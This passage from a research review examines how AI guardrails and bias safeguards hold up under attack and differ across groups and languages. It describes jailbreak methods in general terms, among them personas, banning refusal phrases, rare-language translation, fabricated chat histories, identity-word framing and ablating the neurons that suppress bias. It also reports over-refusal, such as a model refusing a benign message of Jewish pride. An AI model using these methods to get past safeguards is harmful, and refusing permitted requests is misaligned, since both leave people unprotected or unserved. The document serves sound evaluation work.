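*FLEX* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with and without an attack. It turns items from three older bias tests into multiple-choice questions whose right answer is "not enough information", then adds attacks. Some give the model a persona, such as an elderly person when the question is about age. Others make a demand that conflicts with safety training, for example by forbidding the phrases models use to refuse. The rest change the question's wording with a typo, a synonym or a rephrasing that presses for a choice.

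| Model | Right answers, ordinary | Right answers, attacked | Share of right answers the attack reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 78.4% | 14.7% |
| Solar 10.7B | 76.7% | 51.9% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 36.5% | 47.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 40.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5% | 42.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 29.2% | 8.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.9% | 10.9% | 52.7% |

Llama 3 8B did better than Mistral 7B on the ordinary questions but worse under attack, so a developer who compared them only on ordinary questions would have preferred the one more vulnerable to attack. Conflicting demands did the most damage to Llama 3 8B, lowering its accuracy on those questions from 73.4% to 19.5%. They made no difference to GPT-4o, but changes of wording lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 65.4%. Some of those changes were only typos and paraphrases, so GPT-4o may also become less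 fair with users who mean no harm.

These drops show the effect of well-chosen attacks rather than average ones, because Jung and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and paired each with an attack that made GPT-3.5 fail in at least three of five attempts. They also scored any answer that took a side as wrong, so the score can't distinguish stereotyped answers from guesses.

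In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 prompts that ask for a choice between two groups, along with 4,200 adversarial versions of those prompts, and recorded which side the models took. The collection is called CLEAR-Bias. Even without an attack, models that took a side nearly always took the stereotyped one. GPT-4o mini gave the stereotyped answer 78% of the time and its opposite 7% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 48% and 3%. If the models had been guessing, the two rates would have been about equal, so these models had clearly learned the stereotypes.

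They combined the results into a safety score for each category of bias, such as age or religion:

Safety = ½ × (share of refusals and unbiased answers) + ½ × (1 − |share of stereotyped answers − share of opposite answers|)

A model that always picked a side at random would score 0.5, which was also the pass mark. Cantini and colleagues attacked each model only in the categories it had passed. GPT-4o mini passed none, so the table shows only the other nine models. The last column gives each model's average loss of safety across the attacks it understood, and a negative number means the model became safer.

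| Model | Safety, ordinary prompts | Safety, worst attack in each category | Average loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.16 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.57 | 0.27 | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.39 | −13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.31 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 45% |
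| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 14% |

The worst-attack scores exaggerate the harm. Each category has only 20 ordinary prompts, so its scores vary by chance, and the lowest of up to 21 scores under attack would probably fall below the original score even if no attack had any effect. The averages largely avoid this problem. They show that two models with similar scores on ordinary prompts, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 27B, can differ greatly in how fair they remain under attack.

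Translating the prompt into a less common language was the most effective attack, with an average loss of 34%, followed by forbidding refusal language, at 30%. Role-play led to a loss of only 4%. Newer models were usually fairer than their predecessors on ordinary prompts, but in several families they lost more under attack. Cantini and colleagues suggest that better models also follow subtle hostile instructions better. Size may also contribute to the larger losses, since some of the newer models were much larger than the ones they replaced.

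An attacker can also falsify a conversation's history. Many services let the user's software send the earlier messages along with each new one, so the user can invent them. In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) gave 11 models a false history in which the model had already made a biased claim about a group, then asked a follow-up question that assumed the claim was true. The share of biased answers from Llama 3.3 70B rose from 20% when it was asked about such claims directly to 77% with the false history. For Gemma 2 27B, it rose from 2% to 16%.

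The size of this effect depends on which model judges the answers. These figures come from an automatic judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the models tested. With IBM's Granite Guardian as the judge, the rise for Llama 3.3 70B was 13% to 34%. The two judges agreed only slightly better than chance, but under both, the false histories drew out more bias than direct questions in most models.

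Models learn to stay consistent with what they have already written, so a model might also defend a claim in the false history just because the claim is attributed to it, rather than because of a hidden stereotype. Nikeghbal and colleagues present their results as a stress test and say that real users are unlikely to encounter such conversations.

### Switching the suppression off

Better evidence of suppression comes from inside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Debias*, searched three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for the parts of each network that seemed to suppress stereotypes. For each category of bias in BBQ, one of the tests behind FLEX, they took ten questions that the model had answered with a stereotype and ten that it had answered fairly. They then looked for "neurons" (here, single columns of the matrices that control how the model relates words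 to one another) whose influence was similar within each set but differed between the two.

The neurons that Zhang and colleagues switched off held less than 2% of the model's parameters. Without them, the share of fair answers fell from 67–76% to 2–5%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in similar places lowered it by only about a tenth.

The result favors the view that training suppresses stereotypes rather than removing them, since removal would have left these neurons little to suppress. But it has the same weakness as FLEX, because any answer that named a person counted as biased. On average, the models also lost 95% of their accuracy on the bias questions and 33% on other tasks, which included general knowledge and questions where the text did identify the right person. Some of the neurons must therefore do more than suppress stereotypes.

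Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different repairs withstand jailbreaks. They put three types of hostile text around the BBQ questions, including false system instructions and a claim that the user was exempt from ethical rules. The table gives the share of fair answers without and with a jailbreak.

| Repair | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% / 46.9% | 66.6% / 34.5% | 76.4% / 49.1% |
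| An added instruction to be fair | 73.3% / 39.5% | 90.3% / 76.0% | 88.0% / 77.2% |
| Further training through a small add-on | 98.1% / 91.5% | 96.6% / 89.5% | 97.1% / 90.7% |
| Further training of the selected neurons only | 97.2% / 93.8% | 97.4% / 92.3% | 98.2% / 88.5% |

Instructing Mistral to be fair raised its ordinary score slightly but left it worse off under attack than no repair. Further training held up much better, whether or not it targeted the selected neurons. But the jailbreaks were chosen in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the repaired model might do better.

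A model whose repair withstands a jailbreak may still contain the stereotypes it suppresses. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the neurons that hold stereotypes back rather than erasing the stereotypes. Switching off the same neurons in the repaired model would show whether the biased answers return. Anyone can try this on a model whose parameters are public, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could be misused to weaken safeguards.

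### How well models resist jailbreaks in general

If fairness depends on suppression, the success rate of jailbreaks matters. In October 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests from 11 categories, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks.

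| Category | Plain requests | With a jailbreak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

An answer in the hate category counts as unsafe if it presents hatred as acceptable or supplies hateful text that someone could reuse. The models produced such answers fairly often even when asked plainly, so jailbreaks had fewer refusals to overcome. The models refused nearly all plain requests about violent crime, and jailbreaks made a large difference there.

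The small gap for hate may partly be chance. The plain rate of 17.71% represents 34 unsafe answers out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models. If these answers are treated as a random sample, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so a rise of 4 points is weak evidence that the jailbreaks increased hateful output. The category probably also misses milder bias, such as a stereotyped guess about two job applicants.

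None of these rates describe everyday use. Maple and colleagues chose requests that, in a preliminary test of 12 models, at least two had answered unsafely and most had answered safely. The automatic judge adds uncertainty. On 859 answers that people had labeled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, about twice the share it did flag. The labeled answers were presumably harder to judge than most, and the judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown.

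An earlier version of the benchmark, 0.5, found a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models have become safer, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The choice of models alone can change the result a lot. In the new version, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, so the five larger ones averaged about zero. With five models like the smaller ones and three like the larger, the overall gap would have been about 13 points.

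Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether the models recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave replies that the judge misread.

Other tests from 2026 are less reassuring. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against two large open models, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, compared with about 31% against Grok 4.20. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) finds that larger models in the Llama and Qwen families resist jailbreaks much better than smaller ones, but that size does not reliably predict resistance across families. In every model it tested, putting a request inside a jailbreak raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by between 1.7 and 2.9. A model that answers 5% of plain requests harmfully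 would answer 22% to 49% harmfully with a jailbreak.

The most effective attack also varies between tests. Role-play had little effect in CLEAR-Bias, but it was in the most successful category in the MLCommons benchmark, where 35.7% of the answers were unsafe. A developer who tests a model's fairness only against the attacks that worked in one benchmark could easily miss the ones that work in the other.

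### Bias as an opening for attack

Conversely, a bias can help an attacker get harmful content of any kind. *BiasJailbreak* (Lee and Seong, 2024) tested this by presenting harmful requests as fiction-writing tasks and changing only the word that described the person asking. The word referred to either a marginalized group (e.g. "impoverished") or a privileged one (e.g. "wealthy"). As a control, the study also used the same prompt without the word.

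| Model | No identity word | Privileged group | Marginalized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.0% | 18.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4 | 21.0% | 19.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 41.9% | 54.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0% | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Llama 2 | 24.0% | 19.3% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 19.0% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 17.0% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| Phi-mini | 41.0% | 38.3% | 43.9% |

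The jailbreaks succeeded more often with a marginalized identity in all nine models. If the direction of the difference were a coin toss for each model, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of all nine agreeing. The models are not independent, since they share much of their training data and faced similar prompts, but the pattern is probably not just chance.

This result is harder to interpret. The identity belongs to the person asking, not to a target of the harm, so the models were more lenient toward people who said they belonged to a marginalized group. Lee and Seong attribute this to safety training that makes models favor such groups, but they also say the source of the bias is hard to pinpoint, and their experiment doesn't compare the same model before and after safety training. The choice of words could also matter. Each model supplied its own list, and an "impoverished" writer may sound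 more plausible as the author of a crime story than a "wealthy" one.

The paper's count of successes is also weak because it defines a success both as an answer that contains the harmful content and as one that lacks a standard refusal phrase. A harmless story would count under the second, looser definition. If models wrote more harmless stories for one group than for the other, the table would show a difference in how often they refused, not in how harmful their answers were.

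Lee and Seong propose adding an instruction to treat groups fairly as a defence. It worked well for Llama 2, where the jailbreak success rate fell from 28.1% to 17.1% for marginalized identities and from 19.3% to 14.3% for privileged ones. In the other two models they tested, it reduced the gap between the groups at least partly by making jailbreaks more successful for privileged identities. For Phi-mini, that rate rose from 38.3% to 40.8%, while the rate for marginalized identities fell from 43.9% to 42.1%. For Qwen 2, it rose from 16.7% to 19.0%, which reversed the gap. The average success rate stayed about the same in both models, so the instruction did not make them safer overall.

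The newest models in this study date from 2024, so it can't show whether models from late 2026 have the same weakness. Its results suggest no single trend. The gap between the two kinds of identity grew from about 6 points in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 13 in GPT-4o, but fell from 9 points in Llama 2 to 3.5 in Llama 3. The MLCommons figures can't show whether the gap persists, because they are broken down by type of harm and not by who is asking. A fair test of current models would use the same identity words for all of them and count only answers that contain usable harmful content.

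## Safety guardrails that work unequally across languages and social groups

A guardrail can be unfair to a group of people by protecting them less from harmful output or by refusing more of their harmless requests. Studies define the group differently, as the people a prompt is about, the people who write it, or the speakers of its language. A guardrail that is fair under one definition may be unfair under another.

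A single refusal rate can hide both failures. Suppose two groups each send a chatbot 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and the chatbot answers every harmful request it doesn't refuse with harmful content:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| All requests refused | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful compliance | 5% | 40% |
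| Over-refusal | 0.6% | 4.4% |

The chatbot refuses 10% of each group's requests, but it answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones eight times as often for group B. Checking for equalized odds would reveal the difference, because it compares the groups separately on harmful and harmless requests. Making the guardrail stricter or more lenient for group B would reduce one failure but increase the other. To reduce both, the developer has to make the guardrail better at telling group B's harmful requests from its harmless ones.

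### An audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 open models, using four collections of English prompts. One of these, OR-Bench, consists mostly of harmless requests that look risky, along with 655 toxic ones. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each answer was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. These are the OR-Bench results for five of the models:

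| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (−0.032), so a developer can't infer from a high refusal rate that a model is safe. But this result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.4, which suggests that models that refuse more harmless requests tend to comply with fewer harmful ones, though with only 20 models this could be chance. At least one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept both rates low.

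Comparing groups raises another problem. Suppose 80% of a test's prompts about group A are toxic, but only 20% of those about group B, and a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones regardless of group. It will refuse 42% of the prompts about group A and 18% of those about group B, although it treats the groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's rate as though its prompts had the same mix as the whole test:

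Adjusted refusal rate for group C = Σ Pr(refusal given C and t) × Pr(t), for t = toxic and t = harmless

If half of all prompts are toxic, both groups get an adjusted rate of 30%. The difference between the raw and adjusted rates, here 12 points in each direction, comes entirely from the makeup of the test. A caption in the paper describes a positive difference as a sign of over-protection, but the formula doesn't support that reading. The correction made little difference on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and non-toxic statements, in equal shares, about 13 groups; the largest difference in the paper's table is 1.16 points. An adjusted rate still combines justified and unjustified refusals, so it can't replace separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

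Over-refusal rates differ clearly depending on which group a prompt mentions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude, on much weaker evidence, that models protect people with disabilities less than they protect racial and religious groups. Airavata complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 2.58% to 5.66% for the other groups, but it is the only model for which either kind of disability had the highest rate outright. In DeepSeek R1 7B, prompts about mental disability had the lowest rate, at 0.05%, and prompts about Jewish people had the highest, at 0.59%. In Llama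 3.1 8B and two models developed for Arabic, prompts about women had the highest rate. The results support the claim that protection is uneven, but the least protected group varies from model to model.

In 17 of the 21 models, harmful compliance on ToxiGen stayed below 1% for every group, so the choice of judge matters more than most of the gaps between groups. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, put Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate at 1.12%, ten times the first judge's 0.11%. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. A manual check of 50 disagreements doesn't settle which judge is better. The paper reports that a person agreed with the first judge in 47 cases and with the second in 41, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50.

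### The same request about different people

A test can avoid the composition problem by changing only the name of the group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for an essay on why members of some group shouldn't hold important jobs. They filled in each template with 41 groups and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024.

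The models most often refused requests that targeted Jews, Muslims, Mexicans or transgender people. They complied more often when the same requests targeted Taoists, Americans, Canadians, French people or men. The pattern was mostly consistent across models, although GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. Because all of these requests were harmful, the uneven refusals left some groups less protected than others.

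Jewish people were thus among the best-protected groups in this experiment, while Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts about them unusually often in the audit. Both results would follow if models had learned to treat the names of certain groups as a warning sign. Those groups would get more protection and more over-refusal together, and groups whose names carry no warning would get less of both. (Jailbreaks that swap one identity word for another exploit a similar sensitivity.)

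Refusals can also depend on who appears in a picture or whom a model is asked to imitate. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that accept images. Qwen2-VL declined to answer questions about 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, while four of the other models refused no more than 2.2% for any group. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B play women answering a survey on abortion. Over three runs, the model refused at least once for 8.1% of the White personas and 75.0% of those whose race was listed as "Other". A researcher who used only the completed surveys would lose most of the "Other" group.

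### Dialect and toxicity filters

Older research on toxicity filters, which score how offensive a text is, shows that a guardrail can learn to react to a group's way of speaking. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this work. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used training data. Filters trained on those data labeled tweets in the dialect offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The people who labeled the data were part of the problem. Labelers became less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably written in.

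As recently as 2025, *How AI Fails* found that a toxicity model flagged harmless posts more often when they were in African American English than in standard English, at nearly every threshold. Changing the threshold for everyone would therefore not remove the gap. A more lenient threshold for the dialect alone would reduce false alarms, but as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it would also leave the dialect's speakers less protected from abuse.

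Language models can learn a similar bias from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer and supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English than on those in mainstream English, and often scored the mainstream version higher.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to continue sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, Singaporean or White man, while others gave the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English. Saying that the user was Black raised the refusal rate, but writing in either dialect reduced it to almost zero, contrary to what the findings above might suggest. The answers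 to dialect prompts were also more negative, especially about politics and religion.

Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has taught the models to react to explicit identity words but not to dialect. However, their dialect prompts were also much more casual than the standard English ones. One began with "Yo", while its counterpart just asked for a short response. No prompt combined standard English with an equally casual tone, so the models may have been responding to informality instead of dialect. They also created the dialect prompts with the help of a language model, not native speakers.

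If the effect is real, a company that uses both a filter and a language model might block more harmless posts from some people and also give those same people less carefully filtered answers.

### Filters in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters both over-flag and under-protect because they judge the wording of a message instead of what it does. To test this, they gave five open filters two kinds of statements in eleven languages. The first kind was harmless but resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The second was hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows the share of harmless statements flagged, followed by the share of hateful ones missed.

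| Filter | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

All three filters flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in English, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi, or tied for the most. An auditor who measured only false alarms would wrongly conclude that the filters treated Hindi speakers best. The keyword list flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi words are in a different script from the one used in the test.

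PolyGuard seems to fail Arabic speakers both by flagging more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language and by missing far more hate than in English. The evidence for the missed hate is much stronger. The gap between the languages with the most and the fewest false alarms was 12.3 points, and Sabadin and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of 12.6.

A larger model improved filtering in most languages but did little for those where filtering was weakest. Sabadin and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each filter ranked hateful statements above harmless ones; guessing scores 0.5. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version, the average across nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers did much better on the same statements, so better performance was possible.

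Two of the three researchers founded a company that sells harm detection based on behavior, the approach the paper favors, and the third advises it. They tested none of the company's products, and the experiment shows only that existing filters handle wording poorly, not that a filter based on behavior would be fairer. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were also designed to check requests to language models, not to moderate hate speech.

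### Language models tested across countries

Early evidence suggested that language models' guardrails are weaker in languages that are rarer in the training data. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into such languages raised their success rate against GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Another early study found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in these languages as in common ones, even when users weren't trying to elicit it.

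Later results are less uniform. In January 2026, government bodies from eight countries and the European Union published *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreak attempts were acceptable.

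English was not always the safest language. On requests for private information, its rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and 14% for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, but the results show that guardrails can be weaker in English for some requests.

The acceptability rate also measures more than safety, because an answer had to be relevant as well as harmless. Nonsense and made-up facts were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, so a low rate there may partly reflect poor command of the language. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that answers in African languages were more often both unsafe and badly written.

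Vij and colleagues compared the human ratings with those of a judging model. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreement rates are as large as many of the differences between languages. Most often, the judging model had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The human ratings also have limits, since most languages had few raters and the results come from a single run.

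### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

If a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, the cause could be weak safety training in general, a request that is hard to recognize as harmful in any language, or something specific to Swahili. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes with item response theory, a method for analyzing exam results in terms of both the students' ability and the difficulty of the questions. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe one.

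They took 315 requests in ten languages and gave them to 16 models from five companies. Most models ran with four different settings for how random their answers were, which made 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every request ten times, for a total of 1.9 million answers. The probability of a safe answer is:

Pr(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

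| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety |
| δ | The model's extra strength or weakness in this language |
| β | The difficulty of the request in English |
| γ | The difficulty of the language for all models and requests |
| τ | The remaining gap for this request in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If the model is slightly weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.3) and the language slightly harder (γ = 0.2), the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this request also has a gap of τ = 1.5, it falls to 50%. The two drops would look the same in a simple failure rate, but the first calls for better safety training in Swahili and the second for a closer look at the request.

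The data alone can't determine all these numbers. If every request became harder by the same amount in Swahili, the data would fit either a language that is harder overall or 315 separate gaps, one for each request. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in all languages, assumed that their gaps were close to zero, and measured the others against them. In simulations, this method worked well when some requests became harder and others easier. It failed when half of the requests became harder and none became easier. In that case, 60% of the requests it chose had changed, which is worse than choosing at random.

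Still, the remaining gaps seem to reflect real differences, because including them raised the AUROC for predicting held-out answers from 0.887 to 0.939. In Javanese, 44% of the requests outside the chosen 40 had a gap large enough to make them harder than in English, after allowing for the language's overall effect. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical crimes such as theft.

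### When English is the least safe language

Surprisingly, 22 of the study's 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok models that didn't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

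Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so treating all 22 as independent overstates the evidence. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. Chance would produce only one or two if all ten languages were equally safe. The result also contradicts the idea that guardrails always weaken outside English. Other models did fit the older pattern of weaker guardrails outside English, including several GPT models that were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

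On XSafety, a second collection of requests, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight Grok configurations dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations joined it. The reversal is therefore not limited to one set of requests, although the set affects which models show it.

A model might seem safer in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers for signs of this and found them in 2.2%. Excluding these answers raised the unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, compared with 22.3% in English. Complete incomprehension is therefore not the main explanation for the gap, but partial understanding could still explain it if a model recognizes a dangerous word and refuses, or can't write detailed instructions in that language.

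Mistranslation explains some of the largest gaps between languages but not the general pattern. In Bengali, a request for a way to hot-wire a car was mistranslated as a question about warming one up. More than half of the answers were counted as unsafe, though some may have been harmless answers to the mistranslated question. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the remaining gaps.

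Some correctly translated requests may also mean less to a speaker of the other language. Native speakers found a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or US Social Security numbers, in 12 of 30 requests that had perfect translations and very large gaps.

All the requests in both collections were first written in English, which could make them more effective in that language. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the reversal. The second collection can't rule it out, since it has the same origin. Their better argument is that every model received the same translations, yet some were least safe in English and others in Swahili. For the wording of the requests to explain this, it would have to affect the companies' models differently.

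The judging model, GPT-5.2, could have made more mistakes in some languages than in others. Two of the researchers checked 300 answers and agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdict on 93% and 97% of them, though agreement was lower in Bengali and Javanese than in English. Errors of this size could easily change which language comes last for DeepSeek, whose overall unsafe rate was about 3%, but are less likely to explain a ten-point difference in Grok. In a sample of answers, the researchers also found detailed instructions in English and short refusals in the other languages.

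These results don't identify the cause. Companies may have set different priorities for helpfulness and safety, and training that made a model very helpful in English may not have carried over to Bengali. The study also doesn't show whether Grok is better at recognizing harm in Bengali or just refuses more of everything, because it includes no separate set of harmless requests. About 14% of the supposedly harmful requests looked mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. The study counts refusing to answer that question as safe, even though it is over-refusal.

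### What one-dimensional safety means

Zhang and colleagues also used factor analysis to look for patterns in which models answered which requests safely. This method finds the smallest number of underlying scores, called factors, that can account for many correlated results. One factor explained most of the pattern. It was 7.37 times as strong as the second factor in the main collection, well above the ratio of 3 that they required, but only 3.31 times as strong on XSafety. Models that were safer on one kind of harm, such as theft, were therefore usually safer on others, such as hate speech, and a developer can rank models fairly well by a single number.

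The correlation doesn't prove that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, though the researchers take it as evidence of one. A company that works hard on safety will probably train its models on many kinds of harm, so they could do well on all of them even if each harm had a separate mechanism. The study also counts each model's four settings as separate test-takers, and its 16 Grok configurations include the least safe ones tested, which may strengthen the single factor. Better support comes from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite. It found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal.

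A single safety score also doesn't mean that a model protects everyone equally. Two models with the same general safety can have different weaknesses in Swahili, which is why the formula includes δ and τ. The factor analysis grouped requests by type of harm and didn't compare the people those requests target, so it doesn't conflict with the unequal refusals that Khorramrouz and Levy found.

It also doesn't contradict Al Hasan and Biswas, who call safety two-dimensional. They compare refusals of harmless requests with compliance with harmful ones, while the Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues covers only compliance with harmful requests. If one internal mechanism does control most refusals, strengthening it might protect people from every kind of harm at once but also increase over-refusal. This over-refusal would mostly affect the groups whose harmless requests the model represents as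 most similar to harmful ones.

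## How gaps in oversight combine with technical failures, and what laws and standards require

A chatbot with uneven guardrails, or a classifier that is easier to attack for one group than for another, can reach the public because nobody tested for the unevenness or because the people who found it had no power to stop the release. Preventing such releases requires a test that measures robustness and bias together, and someone with the authority to act on the result.

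### How a flawed system passes its tests

Suppose a bank wants to buy a model that decides loan applications. Attackers may alter an application slightly to change the decision, so the bank requires the model to be right on at least 94% of attacked applications. Testing gives these invented results:

| Share of right answers | 95% of applicants | The other 5% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | 98% | 98% | 98% |
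| Attacked applications | 97% | 40% | 94.15% |

The overall rate under attack is a weighted average:

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% = 94.15%

The bank's fairness team compares the groups on ordinary applications and finds no gap. Its security team attacks the model, which scores 94.15% overall and passes. Both teams report their results correctly, but neither is responsible for breaking down the attack results by group, so nobody sees that one group scores 40%.

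Smaller groups can fare even worse. If the model is right 97% of the time for everyone else, it could be wrong on every attacked application from a group that makes up less than 3% of applicants, and its average accuracy would still be above 94%.

A separate pass mark for each group would solve this but would require a larger test. A random sample of 1,000 attacked applications would include only about 50 from the 5% group. That is enough to detect a rate as low as 40%, where the margin of error is about 14 points. If the true rate were 90%, the margin would be about 8 points, and the bank couldn't tell whether the group was below the pass mark. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 applications from that group.

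The bank also has to know who belongs to the group. European data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies. This restriction doesn't cover age or sex, so the bank might lawfully test for bias between men and women but have no lawful way to do so between ethnic groups.

Once the model is in use, affected customers may complain to a helpdesk that treats each complaint as an isolated case. If the bank keeps no central record of incidents, the pattern stays hidden. And if no manager is responsible for the combined result, each team's head can point to a test that the model passed.

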